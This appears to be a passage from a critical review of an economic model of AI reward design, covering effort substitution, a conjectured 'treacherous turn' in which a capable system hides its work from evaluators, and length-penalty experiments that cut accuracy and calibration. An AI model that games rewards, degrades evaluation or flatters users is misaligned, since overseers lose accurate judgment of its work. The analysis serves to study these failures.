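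This depends on the reward for each tested pair staying the same. If the developer instead raised it as the share tested fell, to keep the total reward in step with the total goal, the loss at 1,000 tools would be 85% even with λ = ½. So whether adding tools increases the loss depends on how strongly the reward favours the tested pairs, not only on the share tested.

Wang and Huang say that better evaluation and better training of the system's own aims are complements, so developers should work on both together. But under the inequality they give for this, wider coverage is worth less when the system already cares about the goal, which makes the two substitutes in economic terms. In the table, testing every pair at 1,000 tools would recover 90% of the value if λ is 1 and only 2% if λ is ½. A developer who can train a system to care about the goal therefore needs the extra evaluation less.

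### From gaming the evaluation to degrading it

Wang and Huang's conjecture about a switch from a Goodhart regime to a Campbell regime depends on diminishing returns. A weak system gains a lot by putting effort into good work. As it becomes more capable, further work adds less, and at some point the system gains more by making its output harder to evaluate. Beyond that point, making the system more capable could leave the designer worse off, which Wang and Huang call a capability trap. They describe this as an economic account of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong. In their version, the system's behavior changes because the returns to honest work and manipulation change, while its aims stay the same.

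The argument holds only if the system has an incentive to reduce evaluation, and the model behind the distortion index doesn't provide one. In that model, the system earns a reward for each aspect that the evaluation covers and nothing for the rest, so losing coverage lowers its payoff. For example, with three equally valuable aspects, a budget of 3, λ = ½, and a reward weight of 2 on each of the two aspects that the evaluation covers, the system's best payoff is 7.5. Hiding one of those two from the evaluator would reduce its best payoff to 5.7.

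The system would benefit from manipulation only if the evaluator gave good marks to work that it couldn't follow. In this example, the system produces 2.4 units of quality on each aspect that the evaluation covers. Ignoring the effort that hiding takes, the system would gain by hiding one aspect if the evaluator still credited that aspect with more than 1.8 units. People who mark long, complicated work may well give such credit, and so may reward models. But the conjecture then depends on how evaluators treat what they can't understand, and a designer could respond by giving unreadable work a low mark.

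### Experiments on what the reward leaves out

Wang and Huang suggest testing Proposition 2 by giving the same model more tools and checking whether it does worse on qualities outside the evaluation. No one seems to have published such an experiment, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied how many qualities a reward covers while measuring the ones it leaves out. Malenfant tested Holmström's theory of teams, in which people make too little effort because they share the result, but did not vary which qualities a reward covered.

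The closest evidence is in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). Reward models often favour long answers, so developers commonly add a length penalty. The researchers trained a small Llama model against a reward model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, four times at each level, and measured several qualities that the penalty didn't target.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
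|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor the tendency to give way to a user's opinion changed by a statistically significant amount. Training with the reward model alone left factual accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the damage to both came from adding the penalty that was meant to correct the reward model.

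This looks like effort substitution, since penalising length reduced a quality that the penalty didn't cover. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt, and that reward models tend to favour confidence. The experiment doesn't test Proposition 1, which compares the system's effort with the designer's ideal, because nobody knows that ideal here. It also used only one small language model and one reward model. The researchers describe the result as a Goodhart-type failure and list Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among the closest formal work.

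The multitask model adds a question that a developer could answer before training: do the answers that score well on one quality tend to score well or badly on the other? If the KL penalty again has weight m, then at the optimum adding a small reward of ε for quality i changes the average of any other quality j by

ε × Cov(i, j) / m,

where the covariance is across the model's own answers to the same question. This does the job of the cost interaction C₁₂, and for once the principal can measure it without asking the agent to do anything new.

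For example, suppose half of a model's answers are 200 words long and correct 60% of the time, and the other half are 100 words and correct 40% of the time. With m = 1, a penalty of 1 point per 100 words should reduce the share of correct answers from 50% to about 45%. If the shorter answers were more accurate, the same penalty would raise that share. The formula also gives equal cross-effects for any two qualities, so a fully optimised system would pass the test proposed earlier for maths and science bonuses. If a real system failed the test, its training would not have reached the optimum.

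Lamparth and colleagues report one relationship of this kind. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty should encourage flattery. In their training experiment, they found no clear increase in flattery, but they used a different model and measured flattery differently, so the experiment is not a fair test of the formula.

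The developer has to measure the covariance on answers from the model that will be trained. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the problem to another quality, even if the evaluator knows every answer's true value. Their proof keeps the answers, reward and correction the same and changes only the starting model. The covariance can also change during training, so the developer would have to measure it again after each small step.

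Few developers report this sort of evidence. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models or in the training that uses them. In five, true performance fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues repeated the tests. Another twelve checked that the trained model had improved overall but did not report enough about its other qualities to show whether the bias had moved. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the model's true performance.
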